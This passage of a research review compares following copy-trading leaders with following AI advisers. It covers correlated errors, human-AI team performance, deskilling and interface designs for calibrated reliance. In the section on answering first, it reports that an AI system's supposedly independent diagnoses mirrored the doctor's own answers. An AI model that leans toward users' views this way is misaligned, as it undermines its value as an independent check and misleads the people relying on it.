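| Only the person right | 7 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 8 |
| Adviser right when they disagree | 79% | 92% |
| Both right when they agree | 95% | 89% |

When the person and the adviser make many of the same mistakes, the person has more reason to defer if they disagree, but can catch fewer of the adviser's mistakes. Their agreement is also less reassuring.

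People who ignore the overlap between their own information and an adviser's can become overconfident. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues call this correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (2026). For example, a doctor might think a disease is as likely to be present as absent, then see a blood test that raises the odds to three to one, a probability of 75%. An AI system that has read only the same test also reports 75%. If the doctor treats this as new evidence and triples the odds again, to nine to one, she becomes 90% sure when the probability should still be 75%.

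In Amin and colleagues' model, this double counting can make advice from a weak but informative AI system worse than no advice. A stronger system can make up for the damage if the person still has information the system lacks. If AI keeps improving and people never get better at using its advice, the AI system eventually does best alone.

Asking another AI system may not help much. Suppose two systems are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, an answer they agree on is right 99% of the time. But if each is wrong on 80% of the questions the other gets wrong, the figure is only 92%.

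Real models share errors, though it is hard to say how many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

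Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, however, so models' agreement can easily exceed what random choice would produce. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, including how it accounts for difficult questions.

The same problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any information. The figure therefore overstates how much the models have in common, although Spiro cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

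### Do people and AI do better together?

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Most of those experiments used older systems that did not generate text.

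The researchers' update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI and reaches much the same conclusion. People with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people without it, enough to lift an average person above about 70% of those working unaided. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

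That benchmark is somewhat harsh, because luck inflates the winner's score when the person and the AI system are about equally good, as it does on a leaderboard. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two analyses agree, and they have almost no studies in common.

People and AI did better together when they divided the work. This is only an association, since the experiments differed in many other ways.

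Medical trials show similar gaps. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors scored 74% on written cases without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *From Tool to Teammate* reports better results from a system that compared its assessment with the clinician's and commented on the differences. Clinicians scored 82% to 85% with it and 75% without it. The system alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it.

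Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, gave 101 American doctors cases that generalists had referred to specialists. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the doctors' treatment plans, but many doctors left out good suggestions the model had made, and they still scored below leading models working alone. If the doctors had added all of the model's suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model. A doctor can often add an adviser's ideas to a treatment plan without giving up their own, but can't do this with a yes-or-no answer.

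Some teams beat their AI systems. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams answered 81.7% of questions correctly, although the people alone knew just over a third of the answers. Even picking the best of a team's AI systems for each question, with hindsight, would have been right about 75% of the time.

### The case against overriding

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove exactly when a person working with a more accurate AI system will beat the system alone. If the team always accepts answers that the person and the system agree on, its overrides must be right more often than wrong. In the first example above, only the person is right on 7 questions and only the adviser is right on 27, so someone who overrides the adviser in every disagreement gets 20 fewer answers right than someone who always defers. To come out ahead, the person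 would have to be almost four times as likely to override the adviser when it is wrong as when it is right.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Requiring that a human be able to override every decision could therefore make decisions less accurate.

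The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They may have had information that it lacked. The psychologist Paul Meehl's standard example is a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema but doesn't take into account that the person has just broken a leg. Overriding an algorithm is sensible when a person can point to a missing fact like this, and much less so when they only have a different hunch.

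Campagner and colleagues also examined seven medical studies. In three of them, clinicians working with the AI system did better than either did alone. In the other four, the AI system was more accurate than the clinicians, whose overrides failed the test. Both studies that used real AI tools showed a gain, but only one of the five that used simulated AI advice did. Clinicians may recognize a real system's mistakes more easily than ones researchers have planted, though two studies are too few to tell.

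Deferring to an accurate system is justified only if it predicts what the user cares about. Sánchez describes an American healthcare algorithm that used past medical spending to estimate how ill patients were. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm recommended too few Black patients for extra help. When researchers simulated a version based on illness, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

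### How AI advisers differ from leaders

| | Copy trading leader | AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of skill | Weak, because luck dominates returns | Strong on many tasks with checkable answers, weak in markets |
| Feedback to the user | Fast but noisy | Often slow or absent |
| Number of people who follow one adviser | Usually hundreds or thousands | Up to hundreds of millions |
| Source of shared errors | Copying the same leader | Using the same model, or different models with similar flaws |
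| What the user can lose | Money | Money, health or time, and perhaps skill |

The most important difference is in skill. Joseph and colleagues found that eToro traders' good results persisted no more than chance would predict. By contrast, Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between AI models' scores on published medical cases and their scores on secret ones. A model that did well on one set almost always did well on the other, so choosing it for its record was not performance chasing.

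AI systems also outscore professionals by wide margins on some tests. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), the best model scored 90.3 out of 100 for its choice of diagnostic tests, compared with 66.9 for physicians. But a model with a good average score can still make dangerous mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that directly following an individual model's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model.

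This advantage depends on the task. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, found that hedge funds using AI to trade did better than other funds at first, but their lead shrank. The lead was about 0.5 percentage points a month before 2017 and indistinguishable from zero afterwards, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026). Someone choosing an AI trading agent by its returns has much the same problem as a copy trader, even if the underlying model is very good at medicine.

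Outside markets, even professionals may not notice when a system performs badly. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw one alert at a time, so the pattern was hard to notice. Researchers found it by checking 38,455 hospital stays. Independent tests like this can supply feedback that individual users lack.

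### Does AI make investors move together?

When many people make unrelated errors, the errors largely cancel out. Suppose 1,000 investors estimate a share's value, and each investor's error has a standard deviation of $10. The standard deviation of the error in their average estimate is:

$10 × √[r + (1 − r) ÷ 1,000]

Here r is the correlation between any two investors' errors. The result is $0.32 if r is zero and $3.18, about ten times as much, if r is 0.1. An AI model that slightly influences each of its users could therefore move a market.

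The most direct evidence comes from ChatGPT outages. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) compared trading in 2,340 American stocks during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024 with trading at the same times of day on the previous five trading days.

| During an outage | Change |
|---|---|
| Trading volume of individual investors | −5.6% |
| Share of price movements explained by one market-wide pattern | From 17.0% to 11.4% |
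| Volatility specific to single companies | −12.1% |
| Market-wide volatility | −27.5% |

He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike, and that the resulting waves of selling are overreactions that later reverse. Regulators worry about this kind of herding, which can happen without investors watching one another because they can all get similar answers from the same model.

The results are suggestive, but they don't establish that ChatGPT caused changes this large. A 5.6% drop in individual investors' trading seems too small to explain a 27.5% drop in market-wide volatility. There were also only 21 outages, and some may have fallen on quiet days. If ChatGPT made people buy or sell together, their orders should also have been more one-sided while it was working. He found no significant difference in how one-sided they were, though the balance of orders was steadier. The data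 don't show which investors used ChatGPT or what it told them.

Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues found that trading volume and volatility rose after people began using generative AI in online discussions of investments. News that made a stock more interesting could have caused both.

Professional funds show no such convergence. NBER reports that the average correlation between the returns of any two AI-driven hedge funds was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds with similar strategies. This is only weak reassurance about individual investors, because funds have good reason to build systems that differ from their rivals', while millions of individuals may ask the same chat assistant similar questions.

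Experiments with AI traders also conflict. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the research, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. In another study, models copied analysts' ratings when the ratings appeared in their instructions. The survey found no study that applied standard measures of herding to AI agents trading in live markets.

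Outside finance, Spiro looked for signs that experienced forecasters had adopted AI models' biases after ChatGPT's release and found none. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule out such an effect.

### Losing the skill to do without

Copiers mainly risk money. People who rely on AI for work they used to do themselves may also get worse at it.

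The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Nineteen experienced doctors at four Polish centers had begun using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers looked only at procedures performed without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

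The drop could reflect lost skill, but the study was not randomized. Once the AI was available, the patients doctors examined without it may have differed from earlier patients. Three months is also too short to show whether any loss lasts.

A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters.

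| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped only the inexperienced doctors. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well once the AI was removed as they had at the start, so they had neither lost skill nor learned from the AI.

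The Norwegian trial is evidence against a large loss of skill among experienced doctors. Their odds of finding a growth after the AI was removed were 0.93 times what they were before, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The equivalent Polish figure, 0.69, is below that range, but its own margin of error overlaps with it.

Both results may also be right. The experienced Norwegian doctors got no measurable help from the AI, so they may never have come to depend on it. They also knew researchers were studying their performance, which may have kept them alert. Among the inexperienced doctors, improvement from ordinary practice during the trial could have hidden some loss of skill.

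Even people who usually defer need skill to notice bad advice. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists rated 45.5% of the images correctly, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced ones.

Lost skill also strengthens the case for deferring. If the person in the first example falls from 70% accuracy to 60%, the adviser is right in 86% of their disagreements instead of 79%. But when the system is unavailable, that person will get 60 questions out of 100 right instead of 70.

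## Which interface designs keep people judging for themselves?

Asking people for their own answer before they see an AI system's advice makes them less likely to adopt its mistakes. They also reject more of its good advice, so trials have not shown that their decisions become more accurate overall. Written explanations improved decisions on one kind of task but only raised confidence on another. There is less evidence on copy trading screens. Experiments show that displaying other people's trades changes what investors buy, but the argument for a safer leaderboard is based mostly on arithmetic.

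### Showing other people's trades

The Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), a Canadian financial regulator, has tested several social features in simulated trading. The OSC's *Gamification Revisited* describes an experiment in which 3,509 Canadians each received $10,000 in play money and traded six invented stocks over seven simulated weeks. They earned about $2 for taking part and up to $1.10 more if their portfolios did well.

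One group saw a plain trading screen, and the other four groups each saw that screen with one addition. Three of the additions promoted the same stocks each week.

| Addition to the screen | Trading volume in promoted stocks | Number of trades |
|---|---|---|
| A feed of posts about stocks | 12% more | About 2 fewer, not significant |
| Counts of users buying and selling each stock | No significant change | No significant change |
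| The trades of one "high performing" trader | 18% more | No significant change |
| A leaderboard of weekly returns | Promoted no stocks | 2.5 fewer (14%) |

The OSC suggests that the trader had the most influence because following the trader took the least effort. The screen showed the exact amounts to buy and sell. Participants still had to enter each trade by hand and could copy only one person, so the automatic copying on real platforms may have a larger effect.

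The experiment measured influence but not harm. People who followed the promotions made money in the first weeks, then alternated between gains and losses. All six stocks carried similar risk, so choosing a different one could not add much.

The leaderboard result surprised the OSC, which had expected people to trade more. People in the middle of the ranking did trade more than those at the top or bottom. But this leaderboard ranked the participants themselves and gave them no one to copy, so we can learn little from it about how a ranking affects whom people choose to copy.

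In an earlier OSC experiment with 2,430 people, those who received nearly worthless points for trading made almost 40% more trades, and those who saw a list of the most-traded stocks were 14% more likely to trade them. Showing counts of buyers and sellers had no such effect in the later experiment, perhaps because people had to work out for themselves which stocks stood out.

### Changing the leaderboard

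TraderWagon's copiers largely followed its default order, so changing that order is an obvious thing to try. The platform's own redesign is a poor test because it changed both the layout and the ranking measure. A better trial would randomly assign users different default orders and compare their returns.

Platforms could instead rank leaders by return relative to risk. In the earlier example of 1,000 leaders without skill, the 100 who made the largest bets took nearly all of the 20 places on the first page. If the platform divides each leader's return by how much it usually varies, those 100 should get about two places, in line with their share of the leaders. All 20 leaders on the page would still be there by luck, but copiers would no longer be choosing mostly among those who made the largest bets.

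Leaders can also make their risk look low by collecting small gains until they take a ruinous loss. Ranking leaders by a longer record makes this harder, but it hides newer leaders.

A platform could also show how leaders with similar records performed afterwards. By the earlier calculation, a leader who had just gained 65% could expect to gain only about 0.6% the next month. Platforms have the data to calculate such a figure for their own leaders, and it would be much more informative to a copier than the 65%.

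The record should also include failed portfolios. The leader who bet both ways in four portfolios could advertise a 125% return on one of them, although the four together returned zero.

Where the platform shows the failures also matters. The list in the Heidelberg experiment included everyone who had lost money, but many people with a copy button stopped at the top five names. A summary next to the winner's name, such as "80 out of 100 investors who made the same choice lost half their money," would be harder to miss.

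### Warnings and notifications

Peng's study of Hyperliquid found that a leader's behavior rarely gives useful notice of a collapse. Warnings are therefore more promising before someone starts copying, when the leader's usual leverage is already visible. But stating the odds may not be enough. The Heidelberg participants knew exactly how likely each asset was to crash, and many still switched to the riskiest one after seeing who had earned the most.

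Sending warnings to people's phones could backfire. In a trading-app experiment with 9,000 people by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, push notifications increased the number of trades by 11% and the proportion of trades in risky investments by 8%, according to Finextra's *Trading app gamification can increase risk taking*. The experiment tested features that encourage activity, not risk warnings, but a message that a leader is losing money might still send the copier back to the leaderboard to pick another trader to copy.

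*Trading is a losing game* audited the 14 most popular UK apps for contracts for difference, a type of leveraged bet on prices. It found that 31.6% of their compulsory risk warnings did not comply with the regulator's standards.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they see or accept advice. Medicine and aviation used such steps long before AI advisers existed. A doctor might have to name another possible diagnosis before settling on one.

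*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested the idea on AI advice with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with its level of confidence. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it.

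| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who answered correctly despite bad advice, but people who received it still did much worse than people without AI. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly from one another.

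Overall accuracy barely moved, so people must have gained less from good advice. The figures imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. The total effect of a design depends on how often each situation comes up:

change in accuracy = share of wrong advice × mistakes avoided − share of right advice × right answers lost

The adviser here is wrong 25% of the time, so forcing raises accuracy by about 1 point overall (25% × 19 points − 75% × 5 points). If people reacted the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by 2.6 points. It breaks even when the adviser is right about 79% of the time. Companies should therefore not add the same hurdle to every AI system. It makes most sense where the system is weak or where accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than missing a right one.

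User satisfaction is a bad guide to which design works. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared answering first with seeing a language model's opinion first. It gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher.

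Answering first may still be useful. The AI alone scored about as well as the doctors who used it, so there were fewer mistakes to catch than in the carbohydrate study. Doctors who answered first changed their decisions for the better in 52 cases and for the worse in 12.

When doctors answered first, their answers also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given the doctor's answer, compared with 3% when it had not. An assistant that leans toward the user's view is less useful as a check on it. There seems to be a simple remedy, which is for the software to record the person's answer and withhold it from the AI until the AI has written its own, but the trial didn't test this.

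Hiding the advice behind a button is probably the weakest way to make people judge for themselves when they use modern chat assistants. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people who had to request advice did so on most questions.

### Explanations

An explanation helps when people can use it to check the answer, but otherwise it may only make the answer look more convincing. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns.

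In one study, 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy.

In another study, 80 people answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI answered six out of ten correctly.

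| Shown beside the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanations improved both kinds of decision, which is rare in this research. Only the group that received them scored above the AI's 60%. A likely reason is that readers can find mistakes in a written argument by comparing it with the text of the question, which is harder to do with a description of shapes.

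Each group had only 20 people, so the result needs repeating. The paper also reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for corrected mistakes, which suggests a copying error in one of them. The percentages are consistent with each other.

Other research is less encouraging. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reviews studies in which explanations increased reliance on language models. It also cites work showing that people are more likely to notice whether a model's answers are consistent than whether they are correct.

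Investment advice is closer to the visual puzzles than to the logic questions. An AI adviser's argument that a chipmaker's shares should rise because demand for chips is growing may sound reasonable, but the reader cannot check from the text whether the share price already reflects that demand. In the Korean pension experiment, a short explanation made no detectable difference to how far people followed the advice.

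### Stated uncertainty

If an AI system is right 95% of the time when its stated confidence is high and 55% of the time when it is low, people can save their effort for the doubtful cases. Getting them to do so has proved difficult. Cohen and colleagues found that showing probabilities did not significantly improve accuracy on either the visual puzzles or the logic questions.

The researchers also calculated how people would have scored if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option was clearly more probable than the next, and kept the person's answer otherwise. This rule would have scored 69.5% on the visual puzzles, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities. The calculation was done afterwards on the same answers, so a fresh trial might show a smaller gain. The rule also takes the choice of when to defer away from the person, although it leaves them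 the hard questions.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three simpler changes on about 400 people. Everyone answered first, then saw GPT-4o's advice, which was wrong half the time. One group saw a sentence reminding them to verify the information. Another saw colored highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A third got an argument or calculation without the final answer. The table covers logic questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

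| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% |

Answering first was not enough protection, since people who saw ordinary advice still adopted more than half of the wrong answers. Highlighting reduced that share, but people also seemed to follow less of the good advice, and they rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful. Part of the problem may be that a word's probability measures how predictable the word was, not whether the claim is true.

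The reminder had the best result of the three changes, but the improvement was only just statistically significant and did not appear in a second task, guessing the number of beans in a jar. It is also hard to see why the reminder would help people tell good advice from bad, because it was the same sentence every time and people who saw it spent about as long on the advice as those who didn't. None of the changes significantly improved people's final accuracy on either task.

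The reminder could also lose its effect over time. People tend to ignore warnings after seeing too many that turn out not to matter, which is known as alarm fatigue. Someone who sees the same reminder under hundreds of good answers will probably stop noticing it.

### Hints and questions in place of answers

Leaving out the AI's final answer makes people do some of the work. This reduced overreliance on the logic questions, but in the bean-jar task it mostly discouraged people from using the advice. They had to finish a calculation to find out what the AI recommended. Relative to the time they spent on their first estimate, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who saw ordinary advice. The share who moved toward good advice fell from 91% to 67%. People fall back on their first guess when a hint takes more effort than it seems worth.

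Another approach is to show people the AI's work and ask them questions about it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 214 people, who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. A control group got no questions.

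People who answered questions about assumptions missed the fewest mistakes. They did significantly better than those who got what-if questions, but not significantly better than those who got no questions. The questions did not measurably increase people's workload. People found both kinds together most helpful, although the combination didn't produce the best results.

Another analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict this. It associates the questions about assumptions with less accurate feedback than no questions. But it also shows people doing better on tasks that contain mistakes, while the raw figures show them doing worse. Both reversals would make sense if errors were accidentally counted as correct answers, in which case the analysis would support the questions. As published, the study is weak evidence that the questions help.

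### A second opinion that disagrees

A second AI adviser is useful if it disagrees mainly when the first one is wrong. Suppose two advisers answer 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 90 right. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 18 questions, including 9 of the 10 that the first adviser got wrong. A person could concentrate on those 18. If the advisers share 8 of their 10 mistakes, they disagree on only 4 questions, which include 2 of the first adviser's mistakes.

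An adviser told to object to everything has a different weakness. Its objections don't indicate which answers are wrong, but they may still be well argued. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the chat adviser talked many people out of correct answers they had felt sure of.

Everett and colleagues tested a gentler design, which compared the doctor's diagnoses with the AI's and set out the evidence for and against each one. Doctors in an earlier trial had gained almost nothing from ordinary GPT-4 on the same cases, so the comparison may explain why the AI helped in the newer one. But every doctor who used the AI in the newer trial saw the comparison, and the two trials differed in other ways. A direct test would show the comparison to only half of the doctors using the AI.

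### Correcting copiers' choices by machine

In *Irrationality-Aware Human Machine Collaboration* (forthcoming in *Information Systems Research*), Shen, Jiang and Zheng propose using software to correct copiers' biases. They study alterfactual irrationality, their term for letting irrelevant information affect a decision. They look at two sources of it among copiers, herding and a bias related to the trader's identity.

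A model trained on copiers' past choices would normally learn these biases along with any good judgment. Shen and colleagues train their model to account for the biases, then combine it with the copiers' decisions through the contraction method. In its usual form, this method starts with the options that people accepted and has an algorithm reject the least promising ones.

The new method's win ratio was, in relative terms, 49.0% higher than that of the copiers' own decisions and 10.2% higher than that of the ordinary contraction method. For example, if copiers had picked winners 40% of the time, the new method would have picked them about 60% of the time and the ordinary method about 54%.

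A higher win ratio doesn't necessarily mean more profit. Most copied trades on eToro made money, yet the average one earned almost nothing. The study also compared decisions rather than interface designs, so it doesn't show how copiers would react to the corrections. Software that rejects a leader without telling the copier may protect the copier's money without improving their judgment. It could instead tell the copier that the leader's popularity seems to have influenced the choice and ask whether they still want to go ahead. The study's results don't show that this would work.

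### Approvals, expiry and loss limits

Once a leader or an AI agent has standing authority to trade, the person has no new decisions to make unless the software asks for one. The simplest safeguard is to ask before every trade, but this quickly leads to approval fatigue, in which people accept requests without reading them because nearly all of them are fine.

An agent can give its owner more control by asking for approval of fewer, well-chosen trades. Suppose an agent makes 100 trades a week, and its owner has the patience to examine 10 requests properly. If the agent asks about all 100 and the owner examines 10 at random, the owner will see about a tenth of the bad trades. If the agent asks only about the 10 largest or most unusual trades, and those include 60% of the bad ones, the owner will examine six times as many bad trades.

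The rule for choosing those 10 should apply a threshold to the total traded over a day or week, because an agent could stay below a $1,000 limit on single trades by making ten trades of $100. Only trades that add risk should need approval. If a leader sells at three in the morning and the copier's sale has to wait for approval, the copier may wake up to a much larger loss.

Time limits on permission to copy are meant for people who have stopped paying attention, which may include some of the Autopilot users who kept copying Situational Awareness after its July losses. If permission ends after three months unless the copier renews it, people who do nothing won't keep copying forever. After permission expires, the account should stop opening new positions but keep copying the leader's sales, since a leveraged position that nobody is managing could be more dangerous than following the leader.

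An automatic loss limit reduces the damage from a collapse without improving the average result. Suppose a leader has no skill, and the account's monthly return averages zero with a standard deviation of 20%. Without a limit, about 16 accounts in 100 would finish the month down more than 20%. But if prices move in small random steps, twice as many would fall that far at some point during the month. A limit set at a 20% loss would therefore close about 32 of the 100 accounts, and half of those would otherwise have ended the month above the limit.

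That may still be worthwhile for someone who can't afford to lose more than 20%, but the limit doesn't guarantee they won't. At fivefold leverage, a sudden 10% fall in price costs half the account before the software can sell anything. The limit's effect also depends on whether it is measured from the starting balance or the peak. If an account grows from $1,000 to $2,000 and then falls to $1,200, a 20% limit measured from the starting balance never takes effect, while one measured from the peak triggers a sale at about $1,600.

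### A redesigned copy screen

On an ordinary screen, a copier with $1,000 who is considering the leader with four portfolios sees a return of 125%, two correct predictions out of two and a copy button. The leader trades at tenfold leverage, and the screen doesn't mention the other three portfolios.

On the redesigned screen, the copier first enters the most they are willing to lose, say $200. The leader's record appears only after that, and shows a combined return of zero across four portfolios. A sentence below it uses the copier's own figure: "At this leader's usual leverage, a 2% price fall would cost you $200." The table lists all the changes and the evidence for each.

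| Step | What the screen does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a leader | Sorts by long-term return relative to risk | Conjecture, though field data suggest that copiers follow the default order |
| Before the record appears | Asks for the largest acceptable loss | Trials of AI advice found less overreliance when people had to think first, but didn't test copying |
| Reading the record | Combines all portfolios, including closed ones | Conjecture |
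| Judging the risk | Translates leverage into the copier's own money | Conjecture |
| Pressing the button | Requires a loss limit measured from the peak | Arithmetic shows what it does; its effect on copiers' choices is conjecture |
| While copying | Asks for approval only when the leader takes unusually large risks | Conjecture |
| After three months | Stops opening new positions unless the copier renews | Conjecture |
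| Throughout | Gives no points for trading and sends no notifications that promote it | Trials found that both increase trading |

The copier can still go ahead. Someone who wants a small, risky bet might reduce the stake to $200 and accept that they could lose it all. The redesign has worked if people who copy this leader know what they are choosing, even if just as many people copy as before.

A platform could test the conjectures by adding each step for a random share of people about to copy for the first time. It could then compare everyone's returns after costs, including those of people who decided not to copy, and count how many lost more than they had said they could accept. These would be better measures of success than the number of people who copy, which a screen can reduce just by being annoying.

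## Which rules on pay, disclosure and liability protect people who follow advice?

Leaders have a financial reason to avoid reckless bets only if they bear a substantial part of the losses, and copy trading platforms generally don't require them to. In the European Union, firms that copy trades automatically must check that the trades suit each copier. Most American leaders work outside the rules for investment advisers, and the brokers that offer AI trading agents put the risk of an agent's mistakes on the customer.

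### How much should a leader have to lose?

In the earlier profit-share example, a leader with $100 of their own money, $10,000 from copiers and a 10% profit share did far better from an even bet on gaining 50% or losing 60% than from a sure gain of 1%. If the leader's own stake is W, the two choices are worth the same when:

0.01 × W + $10 = $250 − 0.05 × W

The left side is the sure gain, 1% of the leader's own money plus a tenth of the copiers' $100. The right side is the bet, which has an even chance of earning a $500 profit share but loses 5% of the leader's own money on average. Both sides equal $50 when W, the leader's own money, is $4,000.

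The leader's stake would therefore have to be 40% of the copiers' money. If copiers bring $100,000, the threshold rises to $40,000, so a minimum stake fixed in dollars protects copiers less as they bring more money. Doubling the profit share to 20% doubles the threshold.

Even a 40% stake deters only bets as bad as this one. For a bet with an even chance of gaining or losing 50%, which loses no money on average, the threshold is $24,000. Leaders who dislike risk would need a smaller stake than these figures suggest. But a dishonest leader could cancel out any stake by betting the other way in another account.

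Guan would prohibit profit shares, or at least make leaders bear part of their copiers' losses. If the leader with $100 had to cover 10% of those losses, a failed bet would cost an extra $600. The bet's average value to the leader would fall from $245 to −$55, so the sure gain would be the better choice. But someone with $100 can't pay $600, so the platform would need to hold a deposit.

### Other ways to pay leaders

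A high-water mark doesn't discourage the first bet, because the account starts at its peak. Suppose the bet fails and leaves the copiers with $4,000, and the leader then gains 50%, bringing them back to $6,000. Without the mark, the leader would collect $200 even though the copiers are still down $4,000. The mark prevents this, but it also means the leader earns nothing until the $4,000 has grown by 150%, which is a strong reason to gamble again or start a new portfolio.

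Delaying a leader's pay lets later losses cancel earlier gains. The table shows the average profit share if the leader makes the same choice twice and the copiers withdraw nothing. It ignores the effect of fees on the size of the account.

| When the leader gets paid | Betting twice | Taking the sure gain twice |
|---|---|---|
| After each result | $488 | $20 |
| After each result, with a high-water mark | $438 | $20 |
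| Once, after both results | $313 | $20 |

Delaying the profit share removes the reward for a win followed by a loss, but betting still pays far more on average. If the leader had to wait for twelve results, betting every time would earn a profit share in only about 7% of cases. Those shares would be so large that the average would still be $341, compared with $127 for twelve sure gains. A leader who needs a regular income might still choose the sure gains.

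Under a clawback, the platform pays the leader immediately and takes the money back after later losses. The incentives are the same as with delayed pay if the platform can recover the money. A leader known only by a username may have withdrawn it and disappeared, so delaying pay is easier to enforce. Under both schemes, the leader's profit share can fall to zero but no lower, however much the copiers lose.

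A flat monthly fee, like those on Collective2, doesn't rise when a bet succeeds. But it's expensive for people with little money, since $25 a month takes 30% of a $1,000 account in a year. It also rewards leaders for attracting subscribers, which they may do by taking big risks to climb the rankings.

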